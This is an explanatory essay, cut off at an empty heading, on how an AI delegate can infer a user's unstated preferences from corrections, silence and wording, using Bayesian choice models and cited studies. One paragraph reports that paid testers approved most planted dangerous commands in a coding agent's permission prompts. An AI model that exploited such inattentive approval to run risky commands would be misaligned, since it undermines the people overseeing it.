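# What an AI delegate can learn about a person's preferences from their corrections in conversation

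## Delegates, corrections and preferences people cannot state

An AI delegate is an AI that makes decisions or acts on behalf of one person. It might keep that person's calendar, answer their email, buy their plane tickets or write code for their project. To do this well, it has to decide as the person would have, but most people cannot fully explain in advance how they decide. They are better at noticing a wrong decision when they see it, and they often object. Researchers who study learning from corrections want to know what a delegate can infer from these objections about preferences the person never stated.

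The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) calls such systems "delegation assistants". They plan trips, operate phones and adapt to a user's habits over long periods. People differ in how much they want to hand over. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) would let an AI carry out large parts of a task, but wanted to keep oversight, approval or the final decision. People who keep this control will review what the delegate did and sometimes correct it.

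### One rejected meeting

A supplier asks to meet a user for an hour at 9:00 on Tuesday. The user's delegate finds the slot empty and accepts. The user replies, "No, move it to the afternoon."

The delegate can easily fix Tuesday's meeting, but the next request is harder because the user's reply fits several preferences they have not stated. Perhaps the user keeps mornings for work that needs concentration. Perhaps they dislike this supplier and would rather not start the day with them. Or perhaps they dislike long meetings and find an hour easier to tolerate after lunch. The difference matters if a colleague asks for fifteen minutes at 9:00 on Wednesday. A user who protects mornings would refuse, but one who only dislikes the supplier or long meetings would probably agree. A delegate can weigh these explanations by how probable each makes the reply, but one reply will rarely rule out all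 but one of them.

The reply may also express no lasting preference. The user might have a dentist's appointment that Tuesday, or know that the supplier's office opens at noon. *ProcessPrefBench* (Yang and Liu, 2026) is a test built from three months of real conversations between two knowledge workers and their AI assistants. To filter out such replies, each worker went through their own messages and discarded those that only repaired a fact or only concerned the task at hand. One of the corrections they kept came from April, when a user steered a product analysis away from market-share breakdowns and towards who uses the product and how. Six weeks later the same user asked about a different product without repeating the point, which a good delegate would have remembered.

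### The basic terms

A correction is a reply in which a person rejects, redirects or amends what the delegate did or proposed. "No, move it to the afternoon" rejects one time and redirects the delegate to another. A tacit preference shapes a person's choices, but they have not stated it and may be unable to state it unprompted. In the example, the preference that led the person to say "No" is tacit.

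The decision policy is the full mapping from situations to the choices a person would make in them. For the calendar, it contains the user's answer to every possible request in every possible state of the week. Nobody could write it out, so researchers often use something more compact called a reward function, which gives outcomes or behaviours a numerical score to represent what a person prefers. A reward function for the calendar might subtract points for each morning hour that a meeting takes up and add points for an important client. The delegate would then pick the option with the highest score. The score is a modelling device, and Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) warn in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that a true reward function may not exist where people judge by taste and are inconsistent.

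A labelled comparison is a person's judgement, collected for training, of which of two outputs is better. Developers of language models rely on these comparisons more than on any other kind of human feedback. The person judging is often a paid worker with no connection to the user the model will later act for.

### Why people cannot state some preferences

The term "tacit" comes here from Michael Polanyi, who began *The Tacit Dimension* from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His earlier paper *Tacit Knowing* (1962) gives examples. A cyclist can keep their balance without being able to say how, or even with an entirely wrong theory of how they do it. People recognise a familiar face at a glance, but any description they can give of it would fit millions of others. The British police of the time had witnesses pick the closest eyes, lips and chin from a slide file of 550 facial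 characteristics, and even the resulting composite served only as one clue among others.

Polanyi's explanation distinguishes two ways of being aware of something. When we attend to a face, we rely on its details but are aware of them only as parts of the whole. If we switch our attention to the details, we tend to lose sight of the whole. Something similar plausibly happens when the user looks at the calendar and Tuesday seems like a bad day. The hour, the supplier, the length of the meeting and the deadline on Wednesday all contribute to that impression, but the user could not say how much each one matters.

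A person can therefore recognise a bad decision without being able to state a rule against it, and any explanation they give may be wrong. Polanyi cites experiments in which psychologists flashed nonsense syllables and gave an electric shock after some of them. The subjects soon came to anticipate the shock, but named the wrong syllables when asked. So if the user adds "because I'm always busy in the mornings" to a correction, the delegate has some evidence of the reason but should not treat it as settled.

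The analogy with a witness identifying a face is limited, because facts can show that the witness is mistaken, while a person's reaction is most of the evidence anyone will ever have about their preference. Polanyi's remarks on teaching apply more directly. A teacher who cannot define a thing points at examples of it, and the pupil has to work out what they have in common. Similarly, a correction points at one example of a bad decision, and the delegate has to work out what it has in common with others.

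Tacit knowledge can sometimes be put into words. Polanyi allowed that a motion study might identify some of the movements that keep a cyclist upright, and an experiment on AI delegates found something comparable. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Participants could look back at their choices as they wrote, and a bonus depended partly on how well the agent did. They then made 13 new choices. An agent that saw only the written instructions predicted 71% of the new choices, and an agent that saw only the earlier choices predicted 74%. Seeing just two of the earlier choices, if they were well selected, was enough for an agent to predict as accurately as it did from the instructions.

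An agent with no information about the person scored 65%, so the instructions added only six points, while the choices added nine. Ellis and Huang also had the AI model write a description of each person's preferences from the same 13 choices, and an agent that used those descriptions scored 73%. The preferences could therefore be put into words, but people had trouble doing so themselves. Some of this may be due to a lack of effort rather than ability, since the participants' instructions averaged 239 characters and the model's descriptions averaged 1,546.

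Preferences in other fields seem harder to put into words than preferences between lotteries, which are simple objects. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 317 million judgements of 2.8 million texts, such as votes on jokes and decisions to accept papers. They compared how well the judgements could be predicted by checks that a program can run, by criteria stated in words, and by a model trained directly on the texts. They estimate that words capture at least 85% of the preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61–85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. Spangher and colleagues do not claim that the remainder is tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense. They measured tastes that many people share, and their method does not separate one person's individual preferences from noise, so the result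 is at most suggestive for a delegate with a single user.

### Unmentioned, unrecognised and unformed preferences

A preference can go unstated for reasons that have little to do with Polanyi, and the right response depends on the reason.

Sometimes a person knows their preference but doesn't mention it. Ellis and Huang give the example of a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets an extremely long layover. The traveller could have ruled this out, and a single question would have revealed the preference. People also leave preferences out for reasons other than forgetting. In a study of AI-generated interfaces, *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), participants asked for 332 changes after the researchers prompted them to consider any. Some had already known what they wanted but held back because they could not tell how much of the interface a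 request would change.

People sometimes notice a preference only when something violates it. The writing tool *DimSteer* (2026) is based on the idea that a writer may not know beforehand that a message should be warmer or less deferential, but may recognise it when the tool displays warmth or deference as something to adjust. The user with the 9:00 meeting may be in the same position, in which case they would not have mentioned mornings if asked on Monday for their scheduling rules.

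Sometimes a person has no preference yet. *AcCoRD* (2026), a test of AI agents with simulated shoppers and travellers, includes a shopper who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates in running shoes but wants them as soon as the agent mentions a pair that has them. No direct question could have uncovered that preference before then. The five models tested coped with preferences that the simulated user had left out, but did much worse with those that formed during the conversation. In the calendar case, a user who has never dealt with suppliers before may still be deciding what they want as they type "No", in which case the exchange itself shapes the preference the delegate is trying to learn.

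In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) looked for all of this in real people. They borrowed a distinction from economics between features a buyer can judge straight away, features the buyer must see in examples, and features that require technical knowledge to judge. They asked 25 participants about ten features of a sweater, such as price, neckline and material. Participants could answer, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. No participant answered every question unaided, and 44% used all three options. Participants stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation.

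Saracay and colleagues counted any written answer as a preference, so those percentages are on the high side. Someone who has just read a paragraph about yarn may write something down to be polite. Their finding about differences between people seems more reliable. Apart from gender, no feature fell into the same category for every participant. A delegate therefore cannot tell from the topic alone whether a question will work, nor from a correction such as "No, move it to the afternoon", which would be worded the same in every case.

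This affects how much to delegate. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026) makes "preference specifiability", the extent to which a person can say beforehand what they want, one of the conditions for letting an agent act alone. When people work out what they want by looking at the options, it recommends that the agent draw up a shortlist and let them choose. That is sensible when the delegate is new, but whether it remains sensible after a hundred corrections depends on what the delegate has learned from them.

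### How a correction differs from other feedback

People can guide a delegate in other ways, and each way leaves something different unsaid.

| Feedback | In the meeting example | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | "No, move it to the afternoon," after the delegate accepts 9:00 | The reason, and which other meetings it covers |
| Instruction | "Put supplier meetings after lunch," before any request arrives | Every case the user did not foresee |
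| Rating | A thumbs-down on the 9:00 booking | What would have been better |
| Demonstration | The user books the supplier for 14:00 without the delegate's help | Which features of the booking mattered |
| Labelled comparison | A judge sees a 9:00 and a 14:00 proposal and picks one | Whether either proposal is acceptable |

The user's reply is phrased as an instruction, and Metz and colleagues class corrections, along with demonstrations, as instructive feedback. But a correction responds to something the delegate actually did, and the user makes it to tell the delegate that another course would be better. An instruction given ahead of time concerns situations that the user has to imagine, which people with tacit preferences find hard. A rating, which *RLHF-Blender* (2023) defines as a numerical or otherwise quantifiable judgement of a target, also responds to real behaviour but offers no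 alternative.

Demonstrations are the type of feedback most similar to corrections. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a demonstration as showing the best behaviour, regardless of what the delegate did, and a correction as improving on imperfect behaviour. The improved behaviour may still not be the best. A user who says "afternoon" may have wanted no meeting at all and settled for the smallest change that makes Tuesday bearable. Types of feedback also differ in which options the person considers. In a labelled comparison, the person picks from two options on a screen, while *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats a demonstrator as implicitly choosing among all possible behaviours. With the rejected meeting, it is unclear whether the user compared the afternoon only with 9:00, or also with Thursday, a phone call and a polite refusal.

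Users also correct a delegate without being asked. A developer who collects ratings or comparisons usually decides which outputs people will judge, but a user who makes a correction has chosen that decision from the many the delegate made, which suggests that the mistake mattered to them. It is harder to interpret the decisions they didn't correct. Metz and colleagues note that a system could read silence as agreement, but the participants in *Elicitive User Interfaces* who held back their requests stayed silent even though they did not agree.

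People also correct a delegate by editing its drafts. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* treats edits to an agent's summaries and emails as evidence of preferences that users have not described. These edits require no extra work from users, who would have fixed the text anyway. But they mix personal taste with fixes to plain errors, so the delegate has to separate the two, just as it has to distinguish a morning the user regularly keeps free from one blocked by a dentist's appointment.

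### Three questions about the reply

When a person tells an AI delegate "No, move it to the afternoon", the delegate has to work out which preferences the correction supports, how strongly, and for which future meetings. Learning from such replies differs from learning from labelled comparisons, which developers use in most of their training methods. A correction comes from the person the delegate acts for, at the moment a decision matters to them, but corrections are rare and loosely worded.

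The third question is how much of a person's decision policy a delegate could recover from continued corrections. In *PEARL*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a test close to the meeting example. They simulated ten users with hidden priorities and gave AI models a year of calendar conflicts for each, with feedback after every decision. GPT-5, a model from 2025, had to choose among five clashing meetings 104 times per user and chose wrongly 35% of the time. Its error rate was only about 9% lower in the last quarter of the year than in the first. Li and colleagues also trained a model for the task and gave it a written store of inferred priorities. That model's error rate fell by 76% over the same period. So a delegate can learn a good deal from a year of feedback, at least when the user is a simulation that follows a fixed set of written principles, which a real user may not have.

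## How a correction counts as evidence about what someone values

When a user says "No, move it to the afternoon," a delegate can weigh each possible reason by how likely a user with that reason would be to say this. A user who wants to keep their mornings free would naturally ask for the afternoon, whereas one who dislikes the supplier would more probably have told the delegate to decline the meeting.

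*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* turns this reasoning into a formula. It treats almost any human response to a robot, from pushing its arm to switching it off, as a choice among options. It assumes that people tend to choose options that score well on their own reward function, even when they don't intend to teach the robot anything.

### The formula

The delegate first needs a choice set, meaning the options it assumes the person chose among. A labelled comparison shows these options, but with a typed reply the delegate has to guess what else the person might have said.

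A reward function only scores behaviour, so it cannot directly score options such as sentences, pushes or button presses. The delegate therefore also needs a grounding, which maps each option to the behaviour it indicates. "Move it to the afternoon" might map to a calendar with the supplier at 14:00 and nothing at 9:00. If the words also allow 13:00 or 15:00, the grounding spreads its probability over all three times, and the option's score is their average reward.

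The chance that a person with reward function r chooses option c is then

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

where ψ(c) is the behaviour that c grounds to, and the sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set. The top line makes better options more likely, and the bottom line makes the probabilities add up to one. The number β expresses how reliably the person picks what is best for them. At β = 0 they choose at random. At β = 1, an option that is one point better is about 2.7 times as likely. When β is very large the person practically never picks anything but the best, and each choice becomes a hard constraint: whatever they chose must score at least as well as everything they passed up.

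Psychologists and economists have long used this formula, which they call the Boltzmann-rational model, to describe human choices. There is also a more principled argument for it. If we know only that a person's choices fall, on average, within a certain distance of the best available reward, the formula gives the distribution of choices that assumes the least beyond that fact. β is lower for people who fall further short.

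The last step is Bayes' rule. The delegate multiplies its earlier belief in each reward function by the probability that a person with that reward function would have made this choice, then rescales so that the beliefs add up to one:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) · P(r)

The delegate can update its estimate of the user's reward function after each reply, even when the replies are of different kinds, as long as each reply depends only on that reward function and not on the other replies.

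### How different kinds of feedback fit

| Feedback | Choice set | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled comparison | The two outputs on the screen | Each output stands for itself |
| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given the robot | The planned path, bent to follow the push |
| Language | Every sentence the person might have used | All behaviour that fits the sentence |
| Switching off | Switch the robot off, or do nothing | The robot stops where it is, or carries on as planned |

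Comparisons are the simplest case, but what can be learned from one depends heavily on which two options are compared. If a robot has to cross a room with a rug in it, and a person prefers a path around the rug to a path over it, the robot learns how the person feels about it crossing the rug. It doesn't learn how much the person cares about it reaching the far side, because both paths end there.

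A physical correction takes more interpretation because the person pushes the robot at one moment, and the robot has to work out what the push implies for the rest of its motion. One method finds a new path that passes through the point the person pushed the robot to, keeps the same start and end, and otherwise stays close to the old path while bending smoothly. The robot can then look for reward functions that would make this path better than the paths other pushes would have produced. If a person nudges the arm two centimetres away from a vase, the fact that they didn't nudge it twenty is also evidence about what they value.

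A person who switches a robot off could have let it continue, so the robot can conclude that standing still was better than whatever it was about to do.

The meaning of a person's words depends partly on what they could have said instead. A robot that stands still obeys "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would have told it to stay put. Linguists call this kind of inference pragmatic. It follows from the formula without any special rule, because the formula always compares the chosen sentence with the alternatives.

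People also choose which kind of feedback to give. If someone switches a robot off instead of correcting it, that suggests a correction would not have been enough. Likewise, a user who responds to the 9:00 booking by revoking the delegate's access to the calendar tells it more than one who moves the meeting.

Some roboticists model corrections more simply, ignoring the other pushes and comparing only the original behaviour with the corrected behaviour. In the meeting example, this changes the conclusion.

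### The rejected meeting in numbers

Suppose the delegate has accepted the supplier's hour-long meeting at 9:00 and assumes the user had four options: leave the meeting as it is, move it, decline it or shorten it. The delegate considers three explanations of the user's preferences, treats them as equally likely, and sets β to 1. The table gives the reward of each option under each explanation and shows what happens when the user says "move".

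| The user... | Leave | Move | Decline | Shorten | Chance of "move" | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| protects mornings | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 61% | 33% | 79% |
| dislikes the supplier | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8% | 33% | 11% |
| dislikes long meetings | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 8% | 33% | 11% |

A reward of 0 gives an option a weight of 1, a reward of 1 gives it 2.72, and a reward of 2 gives it 7.39. The four weights add up to 12.11 for every user. Someone who protects mornings says "move" with probability 7.39/12.11, or 61%, and each of the other two kinds of user says it with probability 1/12.11, or 8%. The delegate initially treated all three kinds as equally likely, so its new probability that the user protects mornings is 0.61 divided by the sum of the three probabilities, or 79%.

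We can also measure in bits how much the delegate learned. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The delegate started with three equally likely explanations, which is 1.58 bits of uncertainty. The reply reduced that to 0.96 bits, so the delegate learned about 0.62 bits.

Now suppose the only options were to leave the meeting where it is or move it. A user who protects mornings says "move" 88% of the time. A user who dislikes the supplier or long meetings gains nothing from either option, so the formula gives them a 50% chance of saying "move". The delegate's belief in "protects mornings" now rises only to 47%, and the reply provides about 0.06 bits of information, a tenth of what it provided with four options. So most of the evidence in the four-option case came from the options the user didn't choose. They could have declined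 or shortened the meeting, and users with the rival preferences probably would have.

The delegate's confidence also depends on β. With four options, the delegate ends up 58% sure that the user protects mornings if β is 0.5, and more than 99% sure if β is 3. The user's choices alone can't settle which value is right, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. A careful user with mild preferences therefore looks just like a careless one with strong preferences. This is one of several ambiguities that no number of corrections would remove.

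If the user moves another morning meeting a week later, with the same four options, the delegate's belief goes from 79% to 96%. This assumes that the two replies are independent given the user's preferences. Two replies typed within a minute by an irritated user probably aren't, because the same mood can influence both, and a delegate that treated them as independent would become too confident.

The result also depends on which explanations the delegate considers. Suppose it adds the possibility that the user has a dentist's appointment this Tuesday. For this one decision, the appointment gives the same rewards as protecting mornings, so the reply supports both explanations equally. If all four explanations start out equally likely, each of these two rises from 25% to 44%. A delegate that had not considered the appointment would have attributed the whole increase to a lasting preference.

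The same problem arises when someone corrects a robot for a reason outside its model. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) describes one remedy from earlier work by Andreea Bobu and others. The robot gives a correction less weight if its best current explanation accounts for that correction poorly.

### Options the user never considered

The four-option calculation is valid only if the user had four options in mind. A user glancing at their phone between meetings might have considered only whether to keep 9:00 or push it back. In that case, the delegate should be 47% sure that the user protects mornings, but it is 79% sure. If the three preferences were equally common among such users, the delegate's favoured explanation would be wrong for more than half of those who said "move".

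*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) illustrates the mistake with a shopper. A shop sells two packs of peanuts, an expensive one in flashy packaging and a cheaper one with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

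Freedman and colleagues tested how much such errors matter by simulating people who showed a robot how to cross a grid containing lava. They varied which routes the simulated person could choose from and which routes the robot believed were available. Then they compared the robot's conclusions with those it would have drawn if it had known the actual options. In the median case, the error did no harm because it shifted the robot's beliefs too little to change its route.

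They also proved that errors of this kind can cancel out. If the person would make the same choice from either of two choice sets, then assuming the larger set when the smaller is correct has exactly the opposite effect on the robot's performance to assuming the smaller when the larger is correct. So if both mistakes are equally common, they do no harm on average. But a single user's delegate may well make the same mistake every time, and then the errors would not cancel out for that user.

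The serious failures came when the robot's set of routes included one better than any the person had considered but lacked some that the person had considered. The average loss was then about nine times as large as when the robot's set also included every route the person had considered, and in the worst case it was far larger. The person chose the best route they could think of, but that could be the worst one in the robot's set. When it was, the robot inferred that the person wanted long routes through lava.

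A small version of this can happen to the calendar delegate. Suppose the user considers only leaving the meeting or moving it, but the delegate assumes they could also have asked for a standing rule against morning meetings. Suppose also that the rule is worth 3 points to someone who protects mornings and nothing to anyone else. The delegate reasons that a user who protects mornings would probably have asked for the rule, so when the user only says "move", its estimate of the probability that they protect mornings falls from 33% to 28%, even though the reply was evidence that they do.

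Extra options can therefore raise the delegate's confidence if users with rival preferences would have taken them, as with declining and shortening, or lower it if the user the delegate has in mind would have liked them even more. In the lava grids, a robot that assumed too many options was usually less confident than it should have been, the opposite of what happens in the four-option meeting. Freedman and colleagues recommend erring towards a large choice set because this makes the worst failures rarer, though they warn that their mostly random sets are unrealistic. For a delegate with one user, the advice seems sensible as protection against learning the reverse of the truth, but it does not stop the delegate from becoming much too confident in a roughly correct conclusion.

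Where possible, the delegate could avoid guessing which options the person was choosing from. If it showed "keep, move, decline, shorten" beside each new booking, it would at least know which options it had shown. Freedman and colleagues similarly suggest that a robot might check with the person which options it should assume they were choosing from.

### What the wording adds

So far the delegate has used the user's sentence only to identify one of four options. "No, move it to the afternoon" and "No, I can't think before noon" might lead to the same calendar entry, but the second reveals much more about the user. Two studies that predate the current generation of language models showed how a learner could use that extra information.

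In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) had 104 pairs of people play a game. One player, the learner, steered a robot to collect coloured shapes without knowing their values. The other, the teacher, could see the values and sent messages after each of ten rounds. The researchers sorted the messages by what they referred to. Evaluative feedback, such as "good job", was about what the learner had just done and appeared in 63% of rounds. Descriptive feedback, such as "I think yellow is bad", was about a feature of the objects and appeared in 34%. Imperative feedback, such as "top left would have been better", named something the learner should have done and appeared in only 6%. Teachers tended to describe at first and switch to praise as the learner improved.

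Sumers and colleagues then built a learner that broke each message into a sentiment, positive or negative, and the features it was about. The learner treated the sentiment as a noisy measure of the teacher's values for those features and updated its estimate of them after each message. "Good job" raised the estimate for everything the robot had just collected, while "yellow is bad" lowered the estimate only for yellow.

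This "literal" learner missed a lot of what people meant. Teachers would write just "pink circles", with no word of approval, and expect the learner to collect some. The researchers built a "pragmatic" version with two extra assumptions: a message with neutral sentiment was probably positive, and features the teacher left out were probably not worth pursuing. In live games with new human teachers, the literal learner scored 34.7% of the maximum and the pragmatic one 42.8%. Human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their score, reached 44.3%. A small neural network that learned directly from the earlier games scored 35.0%.

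Imperative messages, which most resemble "move it to the afternoon", were the least informative. In a separate test that gave the pragmatic learner one kind of message at a time, it scored 58.2% with descriptive messages and 31.7% with imperative ones. The reason may be that the learner credits features the person wasn't commenting on. "Move it to the afternoon" is positive about a one-hour afternoon meeting with this supplier, so the learner would count it in favor of the supplier and the length as well as the afternoon. The Boltzmann formula avoids this error when it compares moving the meeting with leaving it where it is, because both options have the same supplier and length, so those features cancel out.

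A delegate would also need to apply the pragmatic assumptions carefully outside the game. A teacher who has only a few colours and shapes to talk about probably mentions the ones that matter, but a user who complains about mornings without mentioning the supplier has given the delegate no reason to think less of the supplier.

*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) examines why people choose to give instructions or descriptions. In its example, a guide advising a tourist who picks mushrooms can give an instruction ("take the spotted red one") or a description ("spotted mushrooms are good"). The instruction is ideal for the patch in front of the tourist but of little use later, when that mushroom may not be there. The description can be less exact for the current patch, but it also applies to other patches.

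In their model, a guide who expects the tourist to visit H patches values a message at

(1/H) × its benefit in this patch + (1 − 1/H) × its average benefit in other patches

When H is 1, only the present patch counts, and the guide gives instructions. As H grows, the guide switches to descriptions. A listener can therefore use the guide's choice to infer how widely the guide meant the advice to apply. An instruction was probably meant for this patch only, so the listener should not generalise far from it, while a description was probably meant to apply elsewhere too.

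Sumers and colleagues tested the model on 99 people, who each advised 28 tourists, for a total of 2,772 messages. Nearly all of the participants used both instructions and descriptions, mostly giving instructions to tourists who would visit a single patch and descriptions to the rest. The researchers then measured how well different simulated listeners would do in future patches after one message. A listener that took the words literally earned 0.79 points on average. Two that assumed a fixed number of patches earned 0.83 and 0.91. A listener that inferred the number from the message earned 0.94, slightly more than one that was told the true number, presumably because people did not follow the theory exactly.

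In the calendar example, this suggests that "move it to the afternoon" is only about Tuesday, while "I can't think before noon" is about mornings in general. But the guides in the experiment had learned exactly what each feature was worth before they gave any advice. A user who has never spelled out a preference may give an instruction because it is all they can put into words. They may care about every morning for the rest of the year and still mention only Tuesday. A delegate should therefore treat a description as good evidence that the user means something general, and an instruction as much weaker evidence that they mean only the case at hand.

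In the colour game, the learner relied on lists of synonyms and a sentiment dictionary to work out what a message was about. Current language models do this easily, but they still have to determine what the choice of words implies about the user. Both studies were attempts to formalise this second step.

### What the timing adds

The timing of a correction is also evidence of what someone values. If a user watches a delegate plan a trip and says nothing about the flight or the hotel, then interrupts when it starts on the restaurant, the objection is most likely about the restaurant. The best data on this come from robotics, where researchers can record exactly when a person intervenes.

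Wang and colleagues used recordings of 120 people who each spent an hour supervising a robot arm as it put blocks into matching holes. The arm sometimes headed for the wrong hole or slightly missed the right one, and participants could grab it and guide it whenever they liked. They believed the robot was learning from them, but it followed planned paths. The recordings cover 7,435 attempts and 3,585 corrections.

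The researchers trained a model to predict when a person would step in, given the arm's motion and the hole the person had in mind. They then used Bayes' rule to infer which hole the person probably wanted from when they stepped in. For corrections in the first 90% of the arm's path, timing improved the guess when the model was otherwise given only where the person had grabbed the arm and which way they had begun to push. When the researchers included the latest corrections too, adding timing made the guess worse. Timing also added nothing once the model was given where the person had let go of the arm, since people usually let go right beside the hole they wanted.

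The timing of a correction is most useful while the correction itself is still incomplete or vague. Timing could therefore be more useful in conversation than in the robot-arm task, because "no, not like that" identifies the problem much less precisely than a hand moving the arm. Wang and colleagues did not test conversation, though, and timing can be ambiguous. Many of their participants waited until the arm had almost finished before stepping in. Someone who corrects late may have been content until then, or may have seen the problem early and waited to see whether it would resolve itself.

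In the same study, a model that used seven features of the arm's motion predicted interventions better than one that used only the efficiency of its path, the usual measure in robotics. People evidently react to more than wasted movement. This suggests that researchers often put too simple a reward function into the Boltzmann formula, but it doesn't refute the formula, which accepts any reward function.

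Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) extended the idea in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, using 876 corrections from the same 120 people and leaving out those that came in the last tenth of the arm's path. Their method converts each correction into many comparisons of the form "this was better than that". Some comparisons cover the period after the intervention, when the path the person chose should score higher than the robot's planned path at each of 30 matching points. The others cover the period before it. If the person grew steadily less happy until they stepped in, each moment before the intervention should score slightly higher than the next.

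Wang and Fitzgerald trained neural networks to score the arm's behaviour in line with these comparisons and tested them in two ways. Goal inference tested how well the network could identify where the person wanted the block. Correction forecasting tested how well another model could use the scores to predict how many seconds remained before the person would step in. The table shows results from when they were choosing between versions of the method. Lower is better in both columns, and the goal error is zero when the inferred distribution over locations matches the target exactly.

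| Comparisons used for training | Error in goal inference | Error in forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| After the intervention, point by point | 0.07 | 1.18 seconds |
| After the intervention, whole path at once | 0.70 | 1.12 seconds |
| Before the intervention, steadily getting worse | 0.16 | 0.94 seconds |
| Before the intervention, improving and then getting worse | 0.24 | 1.11 seconds |

People's actions after stepping in were the best evidence of what they wanted, while events beforehand best predicted when they would object. A method combining the two had the lowest error in inferring goals and the second lowest in forecasting objections, just behind the method that assumed things had steadily got worse. Its difference from the best single method was not statistically significant on either test. The combined method also beat an adapted version of an existing method that learns from both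 kinds of evidence.

Comparing each moment only with the next worked better than comparing every earlier moment with every later one. A correction seems to be decent evidence that things had just got worse, but poor evidence for ranking everything that came before. On the trip, the delegate should suspect that the restaurant made things worse, but it shouldn't conclude that the user liked the flight better than the hotel.

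The method did about equally well on people whose corrections it had never seen. This is encouraging for a robot maker, but less so for anyone hoping to learn one person's tacit preferences, because all the participants had the same job, and what carried over from person to person was presumably what they had in common. The training also used the correct hole's location, and a delegate managing its user's calendar has no known correct answer like this to learn from. Wang and Fitzgerald did not test whether a robot that used these scores would later need fewer corrections.

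### When silence means approval

Most of what a delegate does will draw no reply. In the Boltzmann formula, leaving a booking alone is one of the user's options, so silence should count as a choice. The meeting example can be extended with a fourth kind of user, who is happy with the 9:00 booking and gives 2 points to leaving it and 0 to everything else. Each of the four kinds starts with a probability of 25%. If the user sees the booking and leaves it, the delegate's probability that they are happy with it rises to 74%.

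But users who never saw the booking stay silent whatever they prefer. If the delegate thinks there is a 50% chance that the user looked, silence raises its belief from 25% to only 35%, and if the chance is 10%, to only 26%. If nobody reads the calendar, a hundred unchallenged bookings are no evidence that the user is satisfied. A delegate that treats them as evidence will become steadily more certain of whatever it believed at the start.

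Even when a person is certainly looking, the meaning of their silence depends on their habits. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, asked people to train a virtual dog to chase away rats, using reward, punishment or no response. Silence meant disapproval from some trainers, who rewarded good moves and ignored bad ones, but approval from others, who punished bad moves and ignored good ones. When trainers who responded to nearly everything stayed silent, it revealed little about what they thought of the move.

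Loftin and colleagues modelled silence with two numbers, the chance that a trainer stays silent after a move they think correct and the chance that they stay silent after one they think wrong. If these are 10% and 90%, and the dog's move was as likely to be right as wrong, then there is a 90% chance that a move met with silence was wrong. If the numbers are reversed, there is a 90% chance that it was right. An agent that assumes the wrong habit will learn the opposite of what the trainer is teaching, so the researchers wrote a version of their algorithm that estimates the trainer's habit from situations in which explicit feedback has already revealed the right move.

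In the first two studies by Loftin and colleagues, participants rewarded good moves and ignored bad ones in 125 training sessions, responded to both in 93, and punished bad moves but stayed silent after good ones in only 6. That last pattern is probably how most people treat a calendar delegate, since few would thank it for each acceptable booking. The difference is not too surprising, because Loftin's participants had set out to train something, and some came from dog-training groups, whereas a delegate's user mostly wants to get on with their day. Habits also varied with the setting. Among paid workers recruited online, a large majority responded to both good and bad moves. It seems unwise for a delegate to assume any one habit before it has watched its user for a while.

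An explicit "yes" can be as uninformative as silence if the person gives it without looking. Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. In a test with paid testers, the company replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught only 13.6% of these commands and approved about 86%, and they caught fewer the longer they had been working. Even if they had approved every safe command, an approval would multiply the odds that a command was safe by at most 1.16. Anthropic published these figures to argue for replacing the requests with an automatic check, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so developers who are may be more careful. Still, a delegate would learn very little about what its user values from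 approvals like these, even if it had many of them.

The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work. Plans may contain more to object to than single commands do, but a rejection rate that high also shows that many people read them. An approved plan is therefore much better evidence that the user agrees than an approved command is.

The meaning of silence can also change as a person gets used to a delegate. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, an Anthropic study found that experienced users stop approving each step and let the agent work alone for longer, but interrupt it more often during complex tasks. A new user who approves every step has at least been shown each one. An experienced user may not have seen a given step, so their silence about it is weak evidence of what they think of it. Their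 silence throughout a long, difficult task may be better evidence if they usually interrupt when something goes wrong.

A correction can sometimes show a delegate that the user has looked at its work, which makes their silence about the rest more informative. Suppose the delegate sends a summary of the week's five new bookings, and the user replies, "Move Tuesday to the afternoon." The user has evidently read at least part of the list and was willing to object. Their silence about the 9:00 meeting on Thursday, two lines further down, is now some evidence that they don't mind it, and therefore against the idea that they protect all their mornings. This evidence is inconclusive, since they may have stopped reading at Tuesday or held back because one complaint felt like enough, but it is stronger than their silence about a month of bookings that the delegate never showed them.

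## Which replies in real conversations express a preference

The calculations so far assumed that the user's reply expressed a preference. In real conversations, many objections are about something else, such as a wrong fact or a program that crashes. Researchers have labelled hundreds of thousands of replies to AI systems from programmers and users of general chatbots, which gives rough figures for how often people object and why. Nobody has directly measured how many of these objections express a lasting preference, but a few studies give some idea.

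### Five kinds of objection

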